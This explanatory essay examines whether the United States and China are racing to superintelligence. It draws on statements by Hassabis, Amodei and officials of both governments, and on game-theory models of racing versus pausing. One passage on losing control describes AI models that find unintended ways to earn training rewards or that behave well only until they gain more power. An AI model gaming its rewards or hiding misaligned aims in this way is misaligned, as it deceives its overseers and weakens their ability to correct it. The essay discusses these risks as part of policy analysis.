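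Since 2025, software development has moved strongly in the direction Gwern predicted. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, considered two models from late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a turning point because they made many harder coding problems solvable. In September 2026, he wrote that agentic engineering, or software work done through agents, had taken off that year at OpenAI and almost everywhere else. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for a book that argues against building superintelligence, says companies build agents because users want them. It adds that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers intend this.

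The evidence for the second part of the argument is more mixed. Developers now use reinforcement learning to let language models try things and learn from the results, which fits Gwern's account. But these models still get much of their knowledge by predicting existing text, and Gwern expected systems limited to that method to fall behind. The most successful agents combine both methods.

Medicine has moved from tools to agents less than software has. AlphaFold still only returns a structure, and more than three million researchers use it. Hassabis told Abram that a drug takes about ten years to develop and that only about 10% get through all the clinical stages. Removing the chemist who approves each suggested compound would save very little of that time, so by Amdahl's law an agent would have little advantage over a tool here. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters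 can slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to continue.

Gwern's argument is about autonomy more than generality. A system can be autonomous without being general, as a trading program is, so the argument is a stronger objection to tool AI than to narrow AI. But in practice, long tasks often require both. A coding agent may have to understand a customer's complaint and search through documentation before it changes a line of code, and a system that could only program would get stuck on those steps.

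### The path Hassabis would have preferred

Hassabis told *The Guardian* in 2025 that, given the choice, he would have kept AI "in the lab for longer", worked on more projects like AlphaFold and perhaps cured cancer (reposted by Fanatical Futurist, 2025). When Abram read the remark back to him in April 2026, he said that the best scientists would ideally have built AGI by working together, as physicists do at CERN. He thought this careful approach might have taken a decade or two longer, but that people would meanwhile have benefited from narrow systems that found cures, new materials or new sources of energy.

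Hassabis's ideal differs from the proposal to build narrow AI instead of superintelligence, because he still wanted AGI and described the specialised systems as things his researchers would "break off" from their work on it. AlphaFold uses many ideas from general systems, so even a narrow tool can depend on general research.

Hassabis says ChatGPT made the slower path impossible. Its success showed that companies could turn language models into a major product and improve them with more engineering and money. In the Stanford interview, he called the result probably the most ferocious competition the technology industry has ever seen, and "pretty life or death" for the companies. He compared it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by spending less time on safety even though all of them would do better by cooperating. He added that rivalry between the United States and China makes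 the problem harder.

Hassabis also sees benefits in the race. Progress is faster, and the public can use systems only three to six months behind those inside the laboratories. Millions of users find faults that a company's own testers would miss. A closed research programme would have lacked much of this, so the slower path would have had drawbacks even for someone who cares mostly about safety.

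Hassabis's regret is still notable because he was better placed than most to resist the pressure. He strongly preferred scientific work, and his rich parent company had promised to support it, yet he ended up running Google's race against OpenAI. In August 2026 he handed over daily management of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Huxiu argues that his move marked the end of a period when scientists chose the problems and Google paid for years of research without expecting a quick profit. It also repeats a report, based on unnamed industry sources, that Hassabis had planned to leave and that managers kept him because they feared for the share price. He remains in charge of work on AGI and of Isomorphic Labs.

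### When specialised AI pays

Specialised AI can be very profitable. For years, much of the money that Google and Meta made from AI came from systems that choose which advertisements and videos to show people. Midjourney, which generates images, was profitable by August 2022, according to its founder, David Holz. These companies had a clear task, plenty of data and customers who didn't need the system to do anything else.

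Small models can also be cheaper to run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Nvidia, estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. The researchers argue that small models can do many of an agent's repetitive jobs, such as filling in a form. But most of these are general language models that developers have adapted to one task, so their success is better evidence for smaller systems than for systems trained on only one subject.

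AlphaFold better shows what a specialised design can offer. It can predict a protein's structure in seconds, so DeepMind was able to predict structures for nearly all of the roughly 200 million proteins known to science. DeepMind then gave the results away. Hassabis thinks they would have been hugely valuable if kept private, but that no single organisation could have made as much use of them as millions of researchers could. AlphaFold is therefore strong evidence that narrow AI can benefit the public, but weaker evidence that it can attract as much investment as general AI. Governments and charities may have to pay for narrow tools that mainly benefit people other than the developer.

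### Can competition raise safety standards?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also make companies safer. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff or customers.

He gives hiring as an example. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice they consider responsible, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety. But the evidence comes from the head of a company that benefits from the argument, and he doesn't name the practices or show that rivals adopted them.

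Amodei also accepts that competition can drive a "race to the bottom". His strategy works best for the company in the lead, but he admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Investors can add to the pressure. Martin notes that AI shares fell in September 2026 after the heads of the leading companies called for slower development. But companies do sometimes accept a commercial cost. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share sale because of safety concerns.

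Hiring pressure is likely to spread practices more easily when they do little harm to a company's business. A rival can copy a published safety test in weeks and lose little by it, but a company that holds back a finished model for six months may lose customers to one that doesn't. In the same essay, Amodei goes beyond example and proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside audits and limit how fast companies can develop the most advanced AI.

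## Are the United States and China racing to superintelligence?

American companies are trying to build superintelligence, and the US government wants them to stay ahead of China. There is much less public evidence that China's government is seeking superintelligence. Its main AI policy is to spread AI through the economy. However, Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology companies, has announced that it is aiming for superintelligence.

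### American aims

The commission that called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 proposed that the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give AI equipment the top priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. These proposals were only advice. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission's report offered very little evidence that China was racing to AGI.

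In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared with the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to build AI for scientific research using the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. This is closer to what Aguirre wants governments to fund.

The US administration's general policy is to help American companies win. Its July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, is mostly about loosening regulation, speeding up permits for data centres and exporting American AI. It sets no date or budget for superintelligence.

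Trump defended this approach in September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" bringing up "things that won't happen", and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the lead would threaten national security. David Sacks, co-chair of a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the heads of the AI companies that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it.

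American statements have become harder to interpret because Trump now prefers the name "super intelligence" for AI in general. When the two governments agreed in September to hold regular talks, the White House called them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump also said he and Xi Jinping discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen on November 19, but he didn't define the term, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). An American promise to lead in "super intelligence" could therefore refer to any kind of AI, from a hospital chatbot to a system more intelligent than any human.

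The companies have been clearer about pursuing superintelligence. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI to superintelligence, and that October he set a target of March 2028 for a fully automated AI researcher. Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs in 2025. These companies pay for most of the work themselves. The $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, which OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025, also relies on private money.

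The US government hasn't always acted as if it were in a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship the powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the first country to superintelligence would dominate the world would have little reason to let its main rival buy the hardware.

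### Chinese aims

China's State Council set out its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. It covers six areas, including science, industry, public services and government. Its best-known targets are for AI agents and devices that use AI to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The policy also calls for better underlying models, but it sets no date for AGI or superintelligence.

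Under AI Plus, the Chinese government gives priority to practical uses of AI, in contrast to America's pursuit of superintelligence, but this doesn't mean that China has chosen narrow AI. In medicine, for example, the policy promotes health assistants for the public and help with diagnosis, and Chinese hospitals often use general models for both. Researchers reported in *JAMA* in 2025 that at least 300 hospitals had begun using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose stated goal is AGI. Under the policy, the spread of agents also counts as a success, although Tegmark's test is meant to rule out agents that are both capable and general.

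AI Plus mainly puts general models to use. This still differs from a race to superintelligence, because a ministry can meet an adoption target with models that already exist. But widespread use gives companies revenue and data they can use to build more capable models. If Beijing later decided to pursue superintelligence, it would already have much of the industry it needed.

At least one Chinese company is aiming for superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to it in September 2025. In the first stage, AI learns from what people have written. In the second, which he thought had begun, it uses tools and acts in the world to help people. In the third, it learns directly from the physical world, improves itself recursively and surpasses humans. Wu described AGI as only the beginning and said superintelligence could solve medical problems and invent new materials.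 His plan sounds much like what American companies say.

Wu also runs a company that sells cloud computing, and he used the speech to promote its data centres. Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and he said it would spend more. The original plan averages about $18 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Alphabet now invests annually. The speech is good evidence of Alibaba's ambition, but weaker evidence of what the Chinese government wants.

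Chinese leaders have mostly talked about control and cooperation in 2026. At the White House on September 24, Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Four days later, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing endorsed the new talks. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) adds that the head of China's Ministry of State Security wanted to speed up work on a system for managing AI security risks. Xi has also promoted open-source AI and a global AI governance framework that would involve developing countries.

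Neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, which Rendall and colleagues give as a reason to doubt that they are racing to superintelligence. Chinese companies have even published the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can download them. This is better evidence than public statements, which reveal little about secret plans, and China gains influence abroad by appearing responsible. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously racing, at least in public. But China clearly wants to be a leading AI power, and has said since 2017 that it intends to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

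### The gap between their models

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a model seven months behind would handle tasks about a quarter as long. A user would notice the gap in difficult programming work, but perhaps not in translating a letter. Castillo and Chan report that Chinese models are often cheaper and, by some measures, just as capable. These comparisons leave out unreleased models from both countries.

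One reason the gap stays small is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. If the agencies are right, some Chinese progress depends on American progress, so an American company that moves faster also gives its rivals better models to copy. That would make it hard for the United States to pull far ahead and for China to take the lead through distillation.

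The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers say the chip shortage hurts them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the chip restrictions. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research on its next models. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%.

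The controls have also had gaps. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department filed a rule to restrict such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which the department regards as possible routes to China. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

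Nobody can yet tell what the new rule will achieve. Even the effect of the older controls is uncertain, because no one can observe how good Chinese models would be without them. The seven-month lag reflects money, experience and distillation as well as chips. The controls have probably slowed frontier research in China, but they have also given Beijing a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If Beijing succeeds, the United States will lose much of its influence over Chinese AI.

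### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known military argument in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected automated AI researchers to compress many years of progress into one, quickly leading to a superintelligence that would then speed up weapons research in the same way. A country with a lead of a year or two could have a military advantage like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition lost a few hundred people and Iraq lost tens of thousands. Aschenbrenner thought such a country might even find an enemy's nuclear submarines and shoot down its missiles.

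Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead could make AI safer. With a lead of two years rather than two months, a country could stop for six months to fix a dangerous model and still be ahead. Once it was far enough ahead, the United States could offer China a share of the benefits and negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. He feared that without that lead, a dictatorship could use superintelligence to make its rule permanent.

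Amodei is also worried about dictatorship. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that cooperate. In a September 2026 essay, he called for slower development but still warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He thinks these restrictions protect the lead that makes it safe for American companies to slow down.

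Both men have a financial interest in the subject. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI, and Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that the restrictions would weaken. The fear behind their argument is still reasonable, because a government that already censors its citizens could use very capable AI to watch them all and to replace soldiers or police who might refuse orders.

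Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but point out that an American monopoly could also empower a would-be dictator in the United States. They also doubt several steps in Aschenbrenner's plan. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or lose a conflict without inflicting more damage than the United States could bear. The United States would also have to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals people intended.

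The United States' lead may also be too short. If it is seven months ahead, it can pause for at most seven months before China catches up, and nobody knows whether that is enough time to learn how to control a superintelligence. A longer pause would probably need China's cooperation. This objection applies less to Amodei, who has said that slowing AI worldwide will require cooperation with China.

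### Losing the race, starting a war or losing control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race carries three main dangers. One is that the United States could lose. At most one country can win, and a race could make China, which has other priorities, a more determined competitor. China also has some advantages. Data centres need a great deal of power, and Aschenbrenner himself noted that in a decade China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the entire United States has. Americans who think second place would be a disaster should therefore be wary of provoking a race.

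A race could also start a war. If both sides put AI into their armed forces quickly, leaders would have less time to think in a crisis and might rely too heavily on a system's advice. Rendall and colleagues worry that a country losing ground could even automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This helps if both countries keep to it, but a person who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation has little control over the decision.

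The more serious worry is that one country may fear its rival is about to gain an overwhelming advantage. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that suffers a surprise attack can still strike back. It could lose that ability if its rival's AI could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence without gaps. A country that expected this might attack before the AI was ready.

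James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that AI could cancel nuclear deterrence in this way. He argues that countries could respond with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, such as building decoys or more launchers. An attacker would have to find nearly everything at once. With a 95% chance of destroying each of 14 submarines, it would have slightly less than an even chance of destroying them all, if these chances were independent. They might not be, because a new way to detect submarines could expose the whole fleet.

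Rendall and colleagues answer that a government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may still be quick to attack. Yet they also give reasons to think a preventive war is unlikely. Many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over research that looks harmless. This could change if one side saw clear evidence that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a likely place for a conflict between the two countries.

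The remaining danger is that developers lose control of their AI, which could harm even the winner of the race. A model may find an unintended way to earn its training rewards, or behave well for reasons that no longer apply once it has more power. A developer in a race has less time to find such problems. Competition also takes money and researchers away from safety, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together.

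The least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. A race would raise that chance if it made the developers more willing to take risks. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

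Fearon is also sceptical here and asks how anyone can usefully define an intelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be real, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right that a danger isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine, but this doesn't show that it is likely. They also cite the 2023 survey of experts, in which 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such forecasts are uncertain, but a government can have good reason to give up some speed for safety even if it doesn't think catastrophe is likely, especially if its rival isn't racing to superintelligence.

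### How talk of a race can start one

A security dilemma can also begin with a mistake about what the rival is doing. Suppose American politicians wrongly say that China is racing to superintelligence, and Congress responds with a large programme to get there first. Chinese officials may then suspect the United States of seeking global dominance and start their own programme, which would make the original claim true.

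Chinese state media and officials have already voiced some of this suspicion. Castillo and Chan report that after Amodei's essay, the state-run *Global Times* called his plan a "Cold War playbook" for AI, and the Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Days earlier, the Commerce Ministry had accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on AI. But so far China's clearest response has been to seek independence from American technology, which is different from starting a race to superintelligence.

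Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, concludes that "US-associated actors" created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, although some of those involved probably believe what they say. American companies can use the threat of China to argue for lighter regulation, faster permits and government contracts. They also know more about AI than the politicians they lobby. A similar problem arose in the late 1950s, when the US Air Force warned that the Soviet Union was building far more long-range missiles than the United States. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had only a handful.

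Companies can cite a race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls to keep China behind. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, and partly blamed American regulation. He also wanted to sell more chips to China.

Chinese officials have an interest in persuading other countries that China isn't racing, because American chip controls would then look less justified. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that each country wants to make sure the other can't cut off its access to technology. She told Castillo and Chan that this raises an obvious question for Beijing about what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington is restricting China's access to the most advanced computing power.

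## Can holding back serve a country's own interest?

Holding back can serve a country's own interest if its government thinks a race is likely enough to end in catastrophe and expects its rival to hold back too. Many people who favour racing think instead that a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even if both would be better off without a race. Researchers have examined this claim with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models show what a government would have to believe for restraint to make sense, but they can't predict what the United States or China will do.

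### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

People who think a country always does better by racing are describing a prisoner's dilemma. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at RAND, an American policy research institute. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other chooses. So they both talk, and each spends longer in prison than if both had kept silent.

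In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two equal countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets a larger payoff than the second, but if either country chooses the faster pace, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs.

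In this example with invented figures, coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. A country that holds back against a racing rival has a one-in-four chance of coming first, and the added danger lowers each country's payoff by 1. The table shows the average payoffs, with Country 1's listed first.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
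| Country 1 races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Country 1 does better by racing either way, and so does Country 2. So both race and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back.

Now suppose the danger costs each country 3 instead of 1.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
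|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If its rival holds back, a country now gets 6 by holding back too and only 5 by racing, but it still does better to race if its rival races. This is a trust game, or stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has two stable outcomes, both countries holding back or both racing, because in either case neither country gains by changing course alone.

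The game changes from one type to the other when the loss from the danger equals the average gain from racing alone. Abraham and colleagues write that gain as (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A and B are the payoffs for coming first and second and x is the slower country's chance of coming first. Here the gain is 0.25 × 8, or 2.

A promise to hold back is worth little in a prisoner's dilemma because each country gains by breaking it, so the payoffs have to change. A penalty of 1.5 for racing, such as a trade sanction, would cut the lone racer's payoff from 7 to 5.5 and turn the first table into a trust game. In a trust game, each country does best when both hold back, but each needs assurance that the other will. With the figures in the second table, Country 1 should hold back if it thinks Country 2 is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspections could provide that confidence without punishing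 anyone.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, in which countries earn ordinary returns from AI and any round might produce AGI. Using the values in the first table, if each country sticks to one pace and each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI, restraint becomes stable when holding back earns a country at least 0.11 more per round than racing alone would. If the chance is 50%, holding back has to earn at least 1 more. Useful products from careful development could therefore make restraint easier while AGI seems far off, but they would matter less as it came closer. The model does not show whether careful development earns more, and a country that races might have better products to sell.

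### Why AI may not be an ordinary arms race

Tegmark distinguishes the competition over AGI from an ordinary arms race. He calls it a "suicide race" because he expects both sides to lose if either builds AGI before anyone knows how to control it. If he is right, the United States would gain nothing by beating China to AGI that no one can control.

Grace's comparison in *Time* allows for more doubt. She imagines a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting because another, Bob, might sprint first and take less care. Whether to sprint depends on how much safer a slower pace is, how much one person's care protects the others, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster.

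In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want to race, who believe that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. But such an advantage would probably require a very rapid jump in ability, because a rival could keep up with slow progress or intervene to stop it. A rapid jump would also leave developers little time to check that their methods of control still worked. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be a disaster for the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a government that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage should also recognize the danger of losing control, and should prefer that nobody builds it.

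That preference alone isn't enough to prevent a race. In one of their examples, the US government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control itself. So it builds, even though it thinks doing so could end human life. It would do better to hold back if it were confident that the chance of China going ahead was below 10%.

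Whether two countries prefer restraint depends on how much they value winning, as well as on the chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval. Katzke and Futerman therefore go too far when they suggest that any non-negligible chance of these would make both countries prefer it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a formula for how high the chance must be. Suppose nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence, and catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good. A country whose rival holds back then does better to hold back too if the chance of catastrophe is above 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% if catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

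The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, because it applies when the rival is holding back. Fear of losing therefore can't turn a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does mean a country needs more confidence in its rival before it holds back. One reader of the essay objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning very highly and accept a much larger risk. Building it quickly could let that leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

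*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion because it treats the contest between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that governments care more about being ahead of a rival than about being safe, because a rival could dominate them soon while a loss of control seems further off. A government with these priorities would race. The two sides disagree less about game theory than about what governments value and how far ahead they look.

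### How competition erodes safety

The choice between racing and holding back is often a matter of degree. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each choose a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a randomly drawn skill level. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

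A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The researchers then look for safety levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own level.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when skill can vary by up to twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

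| Teams and enmity | No team knows anyone's skill, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals make disaster more likely because each team becomes less likely to win. A team's low safety level harms it only if it wins, so a team with a smaller chance of winning expects less harm from cutting corners, while the benefit of pulling ahead of the others remains. When all the teams know each other's skill, extra rivals also tend to narrow the gap between the best two, so the leader has to take more risk to stay in front.

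Knowing how skilled the teams are can make a race more dangerous. Teams that know nothing about anyone's skill all choose the same moderate or high level of safety. A team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind will cut its precautions. However, if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill, adding teams lowers the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is then unlikely to win.

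In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged, which supports Grace's point that much depends on how bad it is to come second. A government that dreads defeat by China but thinks human extinction far worse would count as a team with low enmity. It would have more reason to be careful than a government that saw little difference between defeat and extinction.

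### When pausing becomes the better choice

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each decide once whether to race to superintelligence or pause. The model counts catastrophe as a separate loss, which can be larger than the value of winning. Two of the paper's seven authors, Aguirre and Risto Uuk, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban that the paper examines. The table lists the model's variables and their values for a first example.

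| Variable | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | The leader's advantage in capability | 0 |
| σ | Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence | 0.1 |
| W | The winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all) | 1 |
| s | Safety level, which is 1 for a country that pauses | 0.85 when racing |
| C | The cost of catastrophe, compared with a safe win worth 1 | To be found |

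A country that loses safely gets 1 − W. If s is its own safety level and s′ is its rival's, its expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

If a country wins the race, the result may be safe or catastrophic depending on its own precautions, but if it loses, everyone's safety depends on the rival's precautions.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% for equal rivals. A country that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. In the example, B is 1.5, so racing while the other pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. But racing also brings a 15% chance that its victory will be a catastrophe.

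Roussel and colleagues then calculate how costly catastrophe must be before a country prefers to pause. In these formulas, q is the chance that its rival would win if both made the same choice:

- Against a rival that pauses, a country should pause if C is at least [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.
- Against a rival that races, it should pause if C is at least [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

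Each of the two formulas gives a threshold for the leader and one for the follower, which are the same when the rivals are equal. For equal rivals, the threshold against a pausing rival is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.59. Against a racing rival, it is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.86. A country should therefore match a rival's pause once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but it should pause while its rival races only if catastrophe is almost nine times as bad.

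If C is 2, each country's expected payoff is 0.50 when both pause, and a country that races alone gets 0.45, so neither gains by breaking the pause. If both race, each gets about 0.13, while a country that pauses alone gets −0.06. This is a trust game, because pausing is the better choice only if the other country also pauses. If C is only 1, a lone racer gets 0.57, which is more than it would get from a mutual pause, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

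Roussel and colleagues divide the possible results into four "worlds". The table shows which costs of catastrophe lead to each one, for equal rivals and for a leader with an advantage of 0.2.

| World | Stable outcome | Equal rivals | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 1.35 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.59 to 8.86 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, follower races | Does not occur | 1.35 to 3.56 |
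| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 3.56 |

With a lead of 0.2, the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. If the cost C is 2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, because it is likely to win anyway and would rather win safely. The follower races whatever the leader does. Racing against a leader that pauses raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and C would have to be at least 3.56 before the follower preferred to pause too.

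This result weakens the argument that the United States could use its lead to start a joint pause. The lead makes it easier for the United States to hold back, but gives China more reason to race unless China is also very worried about catastrophe. China doesn't have to behave like the follower in the model, though, and so far it isn't obviously racing to superintelligence.

### What shared medical tools could change

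Pausing is more attractive when the winner has less of an advantage over the loser. Suppose, for example, that 30% of the value of a safe win comes from better medicine and similar benefits, and that shared narrow tools give the loser these benefits too. The winner's advantage, W, then falls from 1 to 0.7. For equal rivals, the threshold for pausing falls from 1.59 to about 0.81 if the other side also pauses, and from 8.86 to about 5.91 if it races.

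Roussel and colleagues also try a value of 0.7, but they don't link it to medicine. The 30% figure is invented, and a government may not treat health and security as parts of one prize. A country with excellent cancer drugs would still be in danger if its rival could find all its nuclear submarines. If its leaders care mainly about avoiding conquest, W stays close to 1 however many drugs the two countries share. The tools would also have to keep working after a defeat, so a country would be safer with its own laboratories and software than with a rival's promise to supply the tools.

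### What the model leaves out

A country that "pauses" in this model can still win the race. When two equal countries both pause, each has a 50% chance of building superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe. Pausing in this sense is closer to perfectly careful development than to a moratorium, in which neither country would build it. The "baseline" pace in the RAND model doesn't represent a moratorium either.

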